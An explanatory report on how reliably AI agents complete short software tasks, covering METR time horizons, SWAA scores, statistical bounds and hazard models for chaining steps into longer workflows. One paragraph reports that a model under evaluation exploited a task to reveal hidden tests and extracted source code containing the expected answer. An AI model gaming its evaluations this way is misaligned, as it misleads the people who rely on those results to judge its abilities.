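# Reliability of AI agents on short software tasks and what it shows about longer workflows

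## Short tasks, long workflows and how success is measured

In software work, an AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it run commands, read files and edit code. People give agents jobs of very different sizes, from picking one file name out of four to making a trading simulator run thirty times faster, and agents do far better on the small jobs. An agent that almost never fails at tasks that take a person a minute or two may still be unable to complete a week of work, even though that work looks like a long series of such tasks.

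METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. The paper reports that models at the time succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. Here, "short task" means a self-contained task that takes a skilled person less than about four minutes.

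### The 2025 claim today

The second half of the claim is out of date. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete the tasks that an agent completes at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. In the table that METR (2026) published in January, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its charts in May 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam reads the same model's 80% horizon from METR's chart as about four hours. So on tasks of about that length, where the models of March 2025 succeeded less than 10% of the time, a model from about a year later succeeded roughly 80% of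 the time.

These estimates are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, with a central estimate of 12 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and few remained to set an upper bound. METR has since added harder tasks, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as far longer than the old ones and more open-ended. METR's newest measurements, from 20 November 2026, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this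 length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand and deserve less weight than METR's own charts, but they are consistent with the trend in the other evidence.

These results come from benchmark tasks, which have clear instructions and an automatic scorer. Success rates are lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of agents working alone on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Even on these tasks, success is no longer "under 10%", but agents reach 50% only on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, far short of sixteen. Naam uses OpenAI's data, with his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, to calculate a horizon of only 16 minutes at 80% success, which is 1/33 of the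 horizon he gets by extrapolating METR's trend to current models.

Part of that gap arises because METR bases its human times on people new to the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind the March 2025 claim, timed two groups on issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so an hour on METR's scale may be a few minutes' work for someone who knows the code. This accounts for much of the 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

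No newer model has overturned the first half of the claim, and a success rate of almost 100% has little room to rise. But "almost 100%" could mean 99% or 99.9%. If every step in a hundred-step job must succeed and failures are independent, an agent that succeeds on 99% of steps would finish the job about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for an agent that succeeds on 99.9%.

### Tasks, human times and runs

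METR's Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite behind the Mythos Preview figure, has 228 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six come from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), METR's set of single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the agent has to pick out the shell script from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". Another 157 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, with tasks that take from about a minute to many hours. The last five are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The suite that Kwa and colleagues used includes a nine-minute task in which the agent has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task from the same suite, the agent has to write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the conversion rules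 from examples.

The length of a task is its human baseline time. To measure it, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, excluding the failed ones. In the 2025 data, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, which take only seconds. In a later note on the method's limits, METR explains that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and concedes that counting a failed attempt as evidence of a longer task would increase the measured lengths. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the other 26.

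METR tests agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies tools and manages the loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, within limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR now launches six, according to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

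METR scores each run as either a success or a failure. Many tasks naturally have only these two outcomes. Where a task yields a continuous score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance, and a run just below it counts the same as a run that produced nothing. This matters for any argument about the steps within a run, because a failed eight-hour run gets the same score whether it contains hours of correct work and one mistake or went wrong in the first minute.

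Cheating makes success even harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that its time horizon estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs.

### The success curve

To get from runs to a horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit one curve per agent:

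$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task, and *t* is the task's human baseline time. The fit estimates *h*, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the predicted chance of success is 50%.

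The formula is easier to read as the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which equal (h/t)^β. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and β = 1 has even odds on a 16-hour task, odds of four to one (80%) on a four-hour task, and odds of one to four (20%) on a 64-hour task. The same two parameters determine the horizon at any other success rate. In March, METR (2026) gave the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

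The curve has only two parameters, though, so it cannot fit its top and bottom separately. According to the note on limits, this means the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, and it can fall when an agent improves on very hard tasks. The problem is worse at higher success rates. With β = 1, the formula puts the 99% horizon of a 16-hour agent at just under ten minutes, but METR publishes no such figure. METR estimates that measuring one would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about hundred-step workflows, which depend on very high success rates on very short tasks.

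The formula describes how success falls across a collection of different tasks as the time people need for them rises. It does not refer to steps, and other curves, with other explanations, are possible. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for four hours.

### Once, on average, or every time

If an agent attempts the same task *k* times, we can measure whether it succeeds at least once, how often it succeeds on average, or whether it succeeds on all *k* attempts. METR's time horizons use the average. Succeeding at least once is what matters to someone who can look at six results and keep the best one, while someone who puts the agent inside an unattended workflow cares whether it succeeds every time.

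When the average success rate is 50%, the three measures can be far apart or fairly close together. If every attempt were a coin toss, an agent with six attempts per task would succeed at least once on 98% of tasks and all six times on fewer than 2%. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. METR looked at its runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, sometimes on another third, and never on the rest. So it succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of them.

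In a workflow, a step from the third that the agent completes reliably will probably keep working. But retrying does not help with a step that the agent fails every time, and the average success rate does not show which kind of step comes next.

### Three things called chaining

People who talk about chaining short tasks may mean a batch of unrelated tasks, a list of dependent steps that someone else wrote, or a project that the agent has to divide up itself. A hundred one-minute jobs can illustrate the differences.

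When an agent answers a hundred unrelated questions, a wrong answer to one does not affect the others. The order does not matter, and a hundred copies of the agent could take one question each. An agent that is right 99% of the time gets about 99 of them right, which most people would be happy with. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because anyone could easily split them among many workers.

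Now suppose the jobs are a hundred edits to one codebase, in a fixed order that a programmer has written down. Edit 12 renames a function, and edit 13 changes code that calls the function by its new name. If edit 12 goes wrong, edit 13 starts from a broken program, and the agent may have to notice that before it can do anything useful. This is a chain in the strict sense, a sequence of steps in which each starts from the state the previous one left. A step is one unit of work with its own test of success.

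In the third version, the agent gets the same codebase and a single instruction, such as making the program work with a new database. The agent has to work out the edits itself. They may differ from the hundred the programmer would have chosen, and the agent may learn at edit 60 that its plan was wrong. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task also works this way. It involves debugging a complex system where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal itself may shift as people work on a project.

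The listed edits differ from the unrelated questions in two ways. The edits depend on one another, and they are judged by a stricter standard, because 99 correct answers out of 100 is a fine result, while 99 correct edits out of 100 may leave a program that does not start. Even on the unrelated questions, an agent that is right 99% of the time would get all hundred right only 37% of the time if its errors are independent (0.99 to the hundredth power). A low rate of perfect results is therefore not enough to show that steps interfere with one another.

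Whoever takes on the open project has to plan it, while the programmer who wrote the list of edits had already worked out what needed to change and in what order. That planning may have been the hard part. It also takes time, so the human baseline for the open project is more than a hundred minutes even if each edit takes one minute.

METR's suite includes single steps, in SWAA, and whole projects, in the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but it does not chain SWAA items together. The March 2025 figures therefore compare very short tasks with projects that the agent mostly has to organise for itself. They do not measure how well agents complete a chain of short steps.

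### The premises

The inference from short tasks to long workflows needs some or all of the following.

1. Agents succeed at short tasks almost every time, including the short tasks that turn up in real work.
2. A chain's success rate follows from the isolated success rates of its steps, meaning how often the agent completes each step when it gets that step alone, from a correct starting state. The simplest version is the multiplication rule, which predicts that the chain's rate equals the product of the isolated rates.
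3. Long software work divides into short tasks, and the agent or somebody else can find the division.
4. A step is no harder in the middle of a chain than alone, even though the agent now works on files it has already changed and with a record of its earlier actions in view.
5. When a step fails, a check (any test or review that accepts or rejects the result before the next step starts) catches the failure, and the agent can repair it.

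The hundred questions require only the first premise. The listed edits don't require the third, because the programmer has already divided the work, but they do require the fourth, or checks good enough to compensate if it fails. The open project also requires the third premise, and an agent's record on short tasks provides no direct evidence about it. The second and fifth premises are in tension because the multiplication rule treats every failed step as final, while an agent that can find and repair its mistakes should do better than the rule predicts. Better checks also make the success rate of any single step matter less.

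## How often AI models succeed on very short software tasks

Most of the evidence for the first premise, that agents almost never fail at short tasks, comes from SWAA. METR built SWAA to extend its trend line back to older models. GPT-3, released in 2020, completed none of the HCAST tasks, so METR had to write questions that people answer in seconds to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. Later models soon scored near the maximum on these questions.

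### The questions and how METR chose them

SWAA has five families of questions, three of which are multiple-choice. In file selection, the model picks the file that has some property or is worth reading in a given situation. One question is "Which file is most likely to have a password in it?", with the options "credentials.txt", "installation_notes.txt", "main.py" and "launcher_win.exe". In alert triage, the model picks the team that should investigate an alert, and in request routing it picks the action to take when a request comes in. The other two families are fill-in-the-blank. In one, the model supplies a missing word of code, and in the other it does simple arithmetic, sometimes as a word problem about software.

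Kwa and colleagues tried not to bias the question set for or against models. The question writers ran no models on the questions while writing them, and the team developed its prompt on separate questions. The team started with 71 questions and dropped the five that more than one person failed. METR keeps all but one of the remaining 66 private, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

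To get human times for the tasks, METR timed its own employees who had relevant expertise. They used a custom web app because METR's usual set-up adds seconds to tens of seconds to each measurement, which is longer than some of these tasks take. Timing started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice question, with one guess per attempt. It collected three attempts at each fill-in-the-blank question, and people could keep guessing until they got the answer right or chose to skip the question.

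The SWAA set deliberately excludes the work of getting to know a project. A programmer deciding which file to open has usually spent time learning what the files are for, but everything needed to answer a SWAA question is on the screen, apart from general knowledge. The models also had an easier job than agents normally do, because they answered through a simple prompt, while on the longer tasks METR ran them as agents that could execute Python and shell commands. A SWAA score therefore measures how often a model correctly answers a small question without having to open a file or undo a change.

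### Scores by model

The table gives the average success rates that Kwa and colleagues reported, with models in rough order of release. A number such as 0314 in a model's name is the date of that version.

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | – | – |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 0314 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
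| GPT-4 1106 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| o1-preview | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| o3 | – | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| o4-mini | – | 0.61 | 0.27 |

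GPT-2 could not process enough text at once to work as an agent, so METR assumed it would score zero on the longer tasks. It scored 0.40 on SWAA, which is better than guessing would do, since guessing would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right.

GPT-3.5 is the clearest example of a model that does well on short questions but fails at longer tasks. It got 95% of SWAA right and completed 1% of the HCAST tasks. From GPT-4 onwards, every model with a SWAA score got at least 97%, and the scores no longer track performance on longer work. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 100% on SWAA, but 23% and 58% on HCAST. GPT-4 1106 had the lowest SWAA score of the models from GPT-4 onwards, yet it did better on HCAST than GPT-4 Turbo.

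Tiny differences in reliability could produce the pattern in the table. Long tasks may require some ability that short questions don't test, but the table is not enough to establish that. Suppose, unrealistically, that every HCAST task were a chain of 300 steps and that the multiplication rule held. An agent that failed 0.49% of steps would complete 23% of the tasks, and one that failed 0.18% would complete 58%. Both could easily score 1.00 on SWAA after rounding.

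All of these models are now old. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, all 73 new tasks came from HCAST. METR also re-measured 14 models but left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the models that SWAA separated best, partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the program that lets models call tools. METR's public repository has data for both versions of the suite, but its published analyses of newer models concentrate on time horizons, which SWAA's short questions have little effect on. In March, METR found that dropping SWAA changed the horizons by less than 10%.

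### What a perfect score can establish

Even a perfect score on 66 questions leaves room for failure. Suppose that a model fails a fraction *q* of questions like these, and that each question is an independent trial. The chance that it passes all 66 is (1 − q)^66. If we set that chance to 5% and solve for *q*, we get

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/66} \approx 4.4\%$$

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.4%. The usual shortcut, three divided by the number of trials, gives 4.5%. A model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. If each step failed 4.4% of the time, about half of all chains would fail by step 15, by the multiplication rule.

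The bound on the failure rate is much tighter if every run counts as a separate trial. At about eight runs per task, each model made roughly 528 runs on SWAA. With no failures in 528 independent runs, the bound is 0.57% per step, and at that rate half of all chains would fail within about 122 steps.

A printed score of 1.00 could still include one or two failures, because a plain average over 528 runs would round to 1.00. Two failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.2%, and at that rate half of all chains would fail by about step 58.

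These bounds are the highest failure rates reasonably consistent with the scores, and the true rates may be far lower. A model that passes all 66 questions might fail only once in ten thousand, but SWAA is too small to show this. Establishing even a 99.9% success rate at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 different questions without a failure, roughly 45 times as many as SWAA has.

### Why repeated runs count for less

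Running one question eight times gives weaker evidence than running eight different questions once each. A model that identifies "credentials.txt" as the likely place for a password will probably choose it every time. If the same model misinterprets how a company divides up its alerts, it will probably send a given alert to the wrong team every time. A model's answers can vary somewhat at random, so repeated runs show how consistent it is on that question, but they give little information about the questions that METR didn't ask.

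If all eight runs of a question always agreed, the 528 runs would contain no more information than 66 runs, and the bound would go back up to 4.4%. In practice, runs of the same question are partly correlated. In March 2026, METR tried a model of this in which each task's success rate varies around the rate predicted from the task's length. If the predicted rate is *p*, the variance is 0.1 × p(1 − p), which gives a correlation of 0.1 between two runs of the same task. With that correlation, 528 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.76%.

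The correlation may well be higher. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of tasks that take around two hours and always failed another third, which implies a correlation of roughly two-thirds. That figure is likely too high for SWAA, since long tasks probably vary more in difficulty than SWAA questions do, but it shows how much the answer depends on the assumed correlation.

| Evidence from SWAA | 95% upper bound on failure | Step by which about half of chains fail |
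|---|---|---|
| 66 tasks, no failures, repeats add nothing | 4.4% | 15 |
| 528 runs, no failures, correlation of two-thirds | 2.2% | 31 |
| 528 independent runs, two failures | 1.2% | 58 |
| 528 runs, no failures, correlation of 0.1 | 0.76% | 91 |
| 528 independent runs, no failures | 0.57% | 122 |

The same near-perfect score could therefore mean that chains usually fail within 15 steps or that they usually last more than 100.

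A bigger problem, which correcting for repeated runs cannot fix, is that all of these bounds treat SWAA as a random sample of the short steps in real work. METR chose five kinds of question, removed the questions that people tended to fail, and left out the need for context. The bounds do not apply to other kinds of steps in a workflow. Kwa and colleagues describe one such step, a repository job that took a maintainer less than five minutes and that models never completed.

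### Easy tasks that newer models still fail

In its March 2026 note, METR observed that language models still seem to fail occasionally on tasks that should be very easy. It mentioned these failures because they were distorting its estimates of time horizons, but it gave no failure rate.

The distortion comes from the shape of the success curve, which may predict 99.9% success on very short tasks. If a model succeeds on only 90% of a group of such tasks, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make the failures less improbable. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore move the estimated horizon of a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 by hours.

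One fix METR tried was a reliability ceiling. It multiplied the predicted success rate by 0.995, so that a model is predicted to fail at least one attempt in 200, however easy the task. METR took the figure from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. METR says it did not consider the exact choice carefully.

METR tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The curve with the ceiling did about as well as the ordinary one, so these results give little reason to prefer either. The older SWAA scores don't help much, because a model with a true success rate of 99.5% would score 1.00 after rounding in about half of all tests with 528 independent runs.

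If the ceiling were real, it would matter a great deal for long chains. With a 99.5% success rate per step and no repairs, an agent would complete 61% of hundred-step chains but fewer than 1% of thousand-step chains. Better performance on difficult tasks would not change these figures.

Such a ceiling may not limit the length of useful work, because people make mistakes on trivial tasks too. METR's staff failed 13 of 249 attempts at SWAA, or about 5%. By the multiplication rule, they would have roughly even odds of completing 13 steps without a failure. Yet people with similar skills complete projects with far more steps, perhaps because they are more careful when something depends on the answer, or because they notice and correct most of their mistakes. Their failure rate on isolated questions is therefore a poor guide to how long a project they can finish, and the same could be true of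 agents.

### Between fifteen seconds and four minutes

METR's tests cover tasks of up to four minutes very unevenly. SWAA concentrates on questions that take people 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits how well they can measure time horizons in between.

Models do better on SWAA than the fitted curve predicts from their HCAST results, so success rates jump at the boundary between the two. Some of this may come from the change in format. SWAA only requires a model to answer a question, whereas HCAST requires an agent to navigate an environment and submit its work in the right form. If an agent fails a two-minute HCAST task that it would have passed as a SWAA-style question, the extra length may have little to do with the failure.

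Human times for the SWAA tasks and the longer tasks aren't quite comparable either. SWAA times exclude time spent on general instructions. For the longer tasks, METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task that METR rates at five minutes may therefore involve only two or three minutes of actual work.

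In *How to game the METR plot*, a critic of METR's method objects to the plot in which average success falls steadily each time task length doubles. The straight line in that plot looks good only between one second and one minute, where the SWAA tasks are. Above one minute the points follow a different pattern, and the critic thinks a line fitted to them alone would be almost vertical and explain little of the variation. The critic admits they are not a statistician and are unsure what follows from this. The objection seems to matter little for METR's headline numbers, since the horizons change little without SWAA.

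The objection is stronger against the inference from short tasks to workflows. The near-perfect scores come mainly from questions that take seconds, and the failures come mainly from agent tasks that take many minutes, with few tasks in between. There is good evidence that models can answer the seconds-long questions, but much less about two- or three-minute jobs, such as making a small edit and confirming that the program still runs. These jobs are closer to what people usually mean by chaining short tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe tasks under a minute as tests of knowledge, and in their account the easiest meaningful steps of a real software project take about ten minutes.

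### Short tasks on a screen

Success on short tasks also depends on how the agent has to do them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compares software tasks with other kinds of work, including two computer-use benchmarks. In OSWorld, agents operate desktop programs by looking at images of the screen, and in WebArena they work on websites through the underlying page structure. As of March 2025, the 50% horizons on these benchmarks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. METR's software horizon was then around 100 minutes, so the computer-use horizons were about 1 to 2.5 minutes.

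So agents failed about half the time on some tasks well within the four-minute range. Changing a setting in a desktop program was often harder for the models of early 2025 than changing it in a file, though a person might not think of it as harder. OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR suggests that poor tools may therefore explain much of the gap, but notes that they might not explain the WebArena results.

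The numbers are rough. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it could not measure how quickly success fell with task length and instead used the slope from its own software suite. It estimated how long the tasks take people from the lengths of demonstrations, then adjusted those times because people completed only about 72% of the tasks. The agents on the public leaderboards also used different scaffolds, so their scores are harder to compare.

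These figures are also out of date. METR found that computer use was improving about as fast as software work and was roughly two years behind it. By extrapolation, if horizons kept doubling every four months, a two-minute horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about an hour by November 2026. Even a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would still fail many tasks that take a few minutes.

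Even a few steps of this kind can largely determine whether a workflow succeeds. If a job consisted of 99 reliable file edits and one two-minute task in a desktop program, an agent from early 2025 would have had only about an even chance of completing the desktop task.

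## Predicting success on long tasks from success on short ones

The simplest way to predict a chain's success is to multiply. If a chain has *n* steps and every step has to succeed, then

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times \dots \times P(n\mid 1,\dots,n-1)$$

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. This equation is true of any chain because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. The multiplication rule adds the assumption that each factor equals the step's isolated success rate. Under that assumption, if every step has the same isolated rate *p*, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

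The assumption can be wrong in either direction. An agent that has made eleven good edits to a program can evidently handle that program, so its twelfth edit may be more likely to succeed than its edits in general. But the first eleven edits may also have made the code harder to work with, which would make the twelfth less likely to succeed.

A chain of *n* steps needs a step success rate of *p* = *P*^(1/*n*) to reach a target success rate *P*.

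| Steps in the chain | For 50% success | For 80% success | For 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3% | 97.8% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 99.31% | 99.78% | 99.990% |
| 1,000 | 99.931% | 99.978% | 99.9990% |

For a chain of *n* steps to succeed half the time, each step can have a failure rate of at most about 0.69/*n*. The limit is about 0.22/*n* for 80% success and 0.01/*n* for 99%. A chain with ten times as many steps therefore needs a tenth of the failure rate per step to succeed as often. Raising the success rate of a chain of fixed length from 80% to 99% takes a larger cut in failures, about 22-fold. Even on the most favourable reading, SWAA scores show only that a model's failure rate is below 0.57%, which is low enough for three of the nine entries in the table.

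### Constant hazard

METR's data record how long tasks take people, but not how many steps they contain. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by treating human time itself as the thing that accumulates risk. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far, and here the unit is a minute of human working time. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

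$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where *T*₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life.

Doubling the length of a task doubles the exponent, which squares the success rate. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why we can't assume that an agent that can do one day's work can also do two days' work. Dividing the work differently doesn't change the risk. One 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks.

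An exponential is the only smooth curve for which the success rate on a task of *a* + *b* minutes always equals the rate on an *a*-minute task times the rate on a *b*-minute task. An exponential curve requires a constant hazard, so if the hazard varies, we can't get the success rate on long tasks by multiplying average success rates on shorter ones.

The model can be tested by comparing the 50% and 80% horizons. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives *t* = *T*₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the measurements are. Across all the models in its data, though, METR found a ratio of about 0.2. METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are about 70 minutes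 for the 80% horizon and 12 hours for the 50% horizon, a ratio of only 0.1.

Ord also laid exponential curves over METR's plotted results for six agents. They fitted better than METR's curve for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter and METR's curve has two, but he ran no formal comparison and said that somebody should. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If that were right, it would strongly support the multiplication rule.

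The constant-hazard model did not fit people's results. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would put their success rate at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. Another possibility, which Ord pointed out, is that the plot combines people of different abilities. The success rate of such a group would decline more slowly than an exponential even if each person's hazard were constant.

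If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, would be about 1/70 of its 50% horizon. METR found in 2025 that horizons were doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that rate, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If horizons double every four months, the delay would be about two years.

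### Declining hazard

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits this to a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, the standard next step up from an exponential in the study of failure times. We can write it as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

The new parameter, *k*, is the shape parameter. When *k* = 1, the hazard is constant and the model is the same as Ord's original. When *k* is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine that wears out. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

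Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model. Ord describes them as clustering around 0.6, while *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9. The estimate for people was about 0.37. At *k* = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the agent gets twice as far into a task, and at 0.37 it drops by about 35%. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Newer models had a lower hazard than older ones at every point in a task, but roughly the same *k*.

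A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential, because the exponential is a special case of it. Ord says that a better fit alone would not have persuaded him, but he found it convincing that every model's estimated shape parameter was on the same side of 1, the value at which the curve is exponential. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models all attempted much the same tasks, and anything odd about the mix would push all the estimates in the same direction.

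The measured 80% horizons are consistent with a Weibull shape parameter, *k*, below 1. A ratio of 0.25 between the 80% and 50% horizons implies a *k* of about 0.82, and a ratio of 0.2 implies about 0.70. But the *k* values of individual models are hard to interpret. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like *k*, because its 50% horizon was very good and its 80% horizon only average, but its *k* looked like that of other models. This left him "pretty puzzled", and he suspects there isn't enough data on any single model.

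### An agent with a 12-hour horizon

The table compares three curves for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours (720 minutes). In METR's curve, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β. Here β is 0.83, which makes the curve as steep as the Weibull curve at 12 hours.

| | Constant hazard | METR's curve, β = 0.83 | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 4-minute task | 99.6% | 98.7% | 97.0% |
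| That rate multiplied over 180 tasks | 50% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Success on a 12-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 36% | 35% |
| 80% horizon | 3 h 52 min | 2 h 16 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 99% horizon | 10 min | 2.9 min | 37 s |

The constant hazard and the Weibull curve both put success on a single 12-hour task at 50%. For a four-minute task, the constant hazard gives 99.6% and the Weibull curve gives 97.0%. This small difference compounds over many tasks. If we multiply each rate over 180 four-minute tasks, which add up to 12 hours, the chance of completing all of them is 50% with the constant hazard and 0.4% with the Weibull curve.

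So on the Weibull curve, a 12-hour task is far easier than 180 separate four-minute tasks that all have to succeed. If we take the curve literally as a description of what happens within a task, the agent has a 3% chance of failing in the first four minutes and only about a 0.2% chance of failing in the last four, provided it gets that far. One plausible explanation is that a task is riskiest at the start, when the agent has to understand the instructions and find its way around, and 180 separate tasks would mean 180 starts. But we can't use the curve to test this explanation, because METR's runs show only whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong.

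METR's curve also has a falling hazard when β is 1 or less. With β = 1, the hazard at time *t* is 1/(*h* + *t*), so at the agent's 50% horizon it is half its starting value. Both two-parameter curves therefore depart from a constant hazard in the same direction, and they differ from each other at the extremes.

METR's usual curve and the Weibull fit the data almost equally well. Ord reports that METR's curve fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison. When METR tested its alternative curves on tasks left out of the fitting, the two did about equally well. A version of METR's curve with a single slope for all models did best, probably because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

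The choice of curve matters a great deal at 99% success. Ord says that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the one from METR's curve, but the ratio depends on which fits are compared, and for the two curves in the table it is only about a fifth. Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

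### Mixed difficulty

The curve can also decline without the hazard declining within any task. For example, if half of all types of step always succeed and the other half succeed 90% of the time, the average success rate is 95%. In chains that repeat one type of step 20 times, those of the easy type always succeed and those of the harder type succeed 12% of the time (0.9 to the twentieth power), so on average 56% of chains succeed. Raising the average rate to the twentieth power gives 36%.

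An observer who didn't know about the two types would see the failure rate fall from 5% on the first step to about 1% on the twenty-first, even though no chain got easier as it went on. By then, 89% of the chains still going consist of easy steps, because most of the others have failed.

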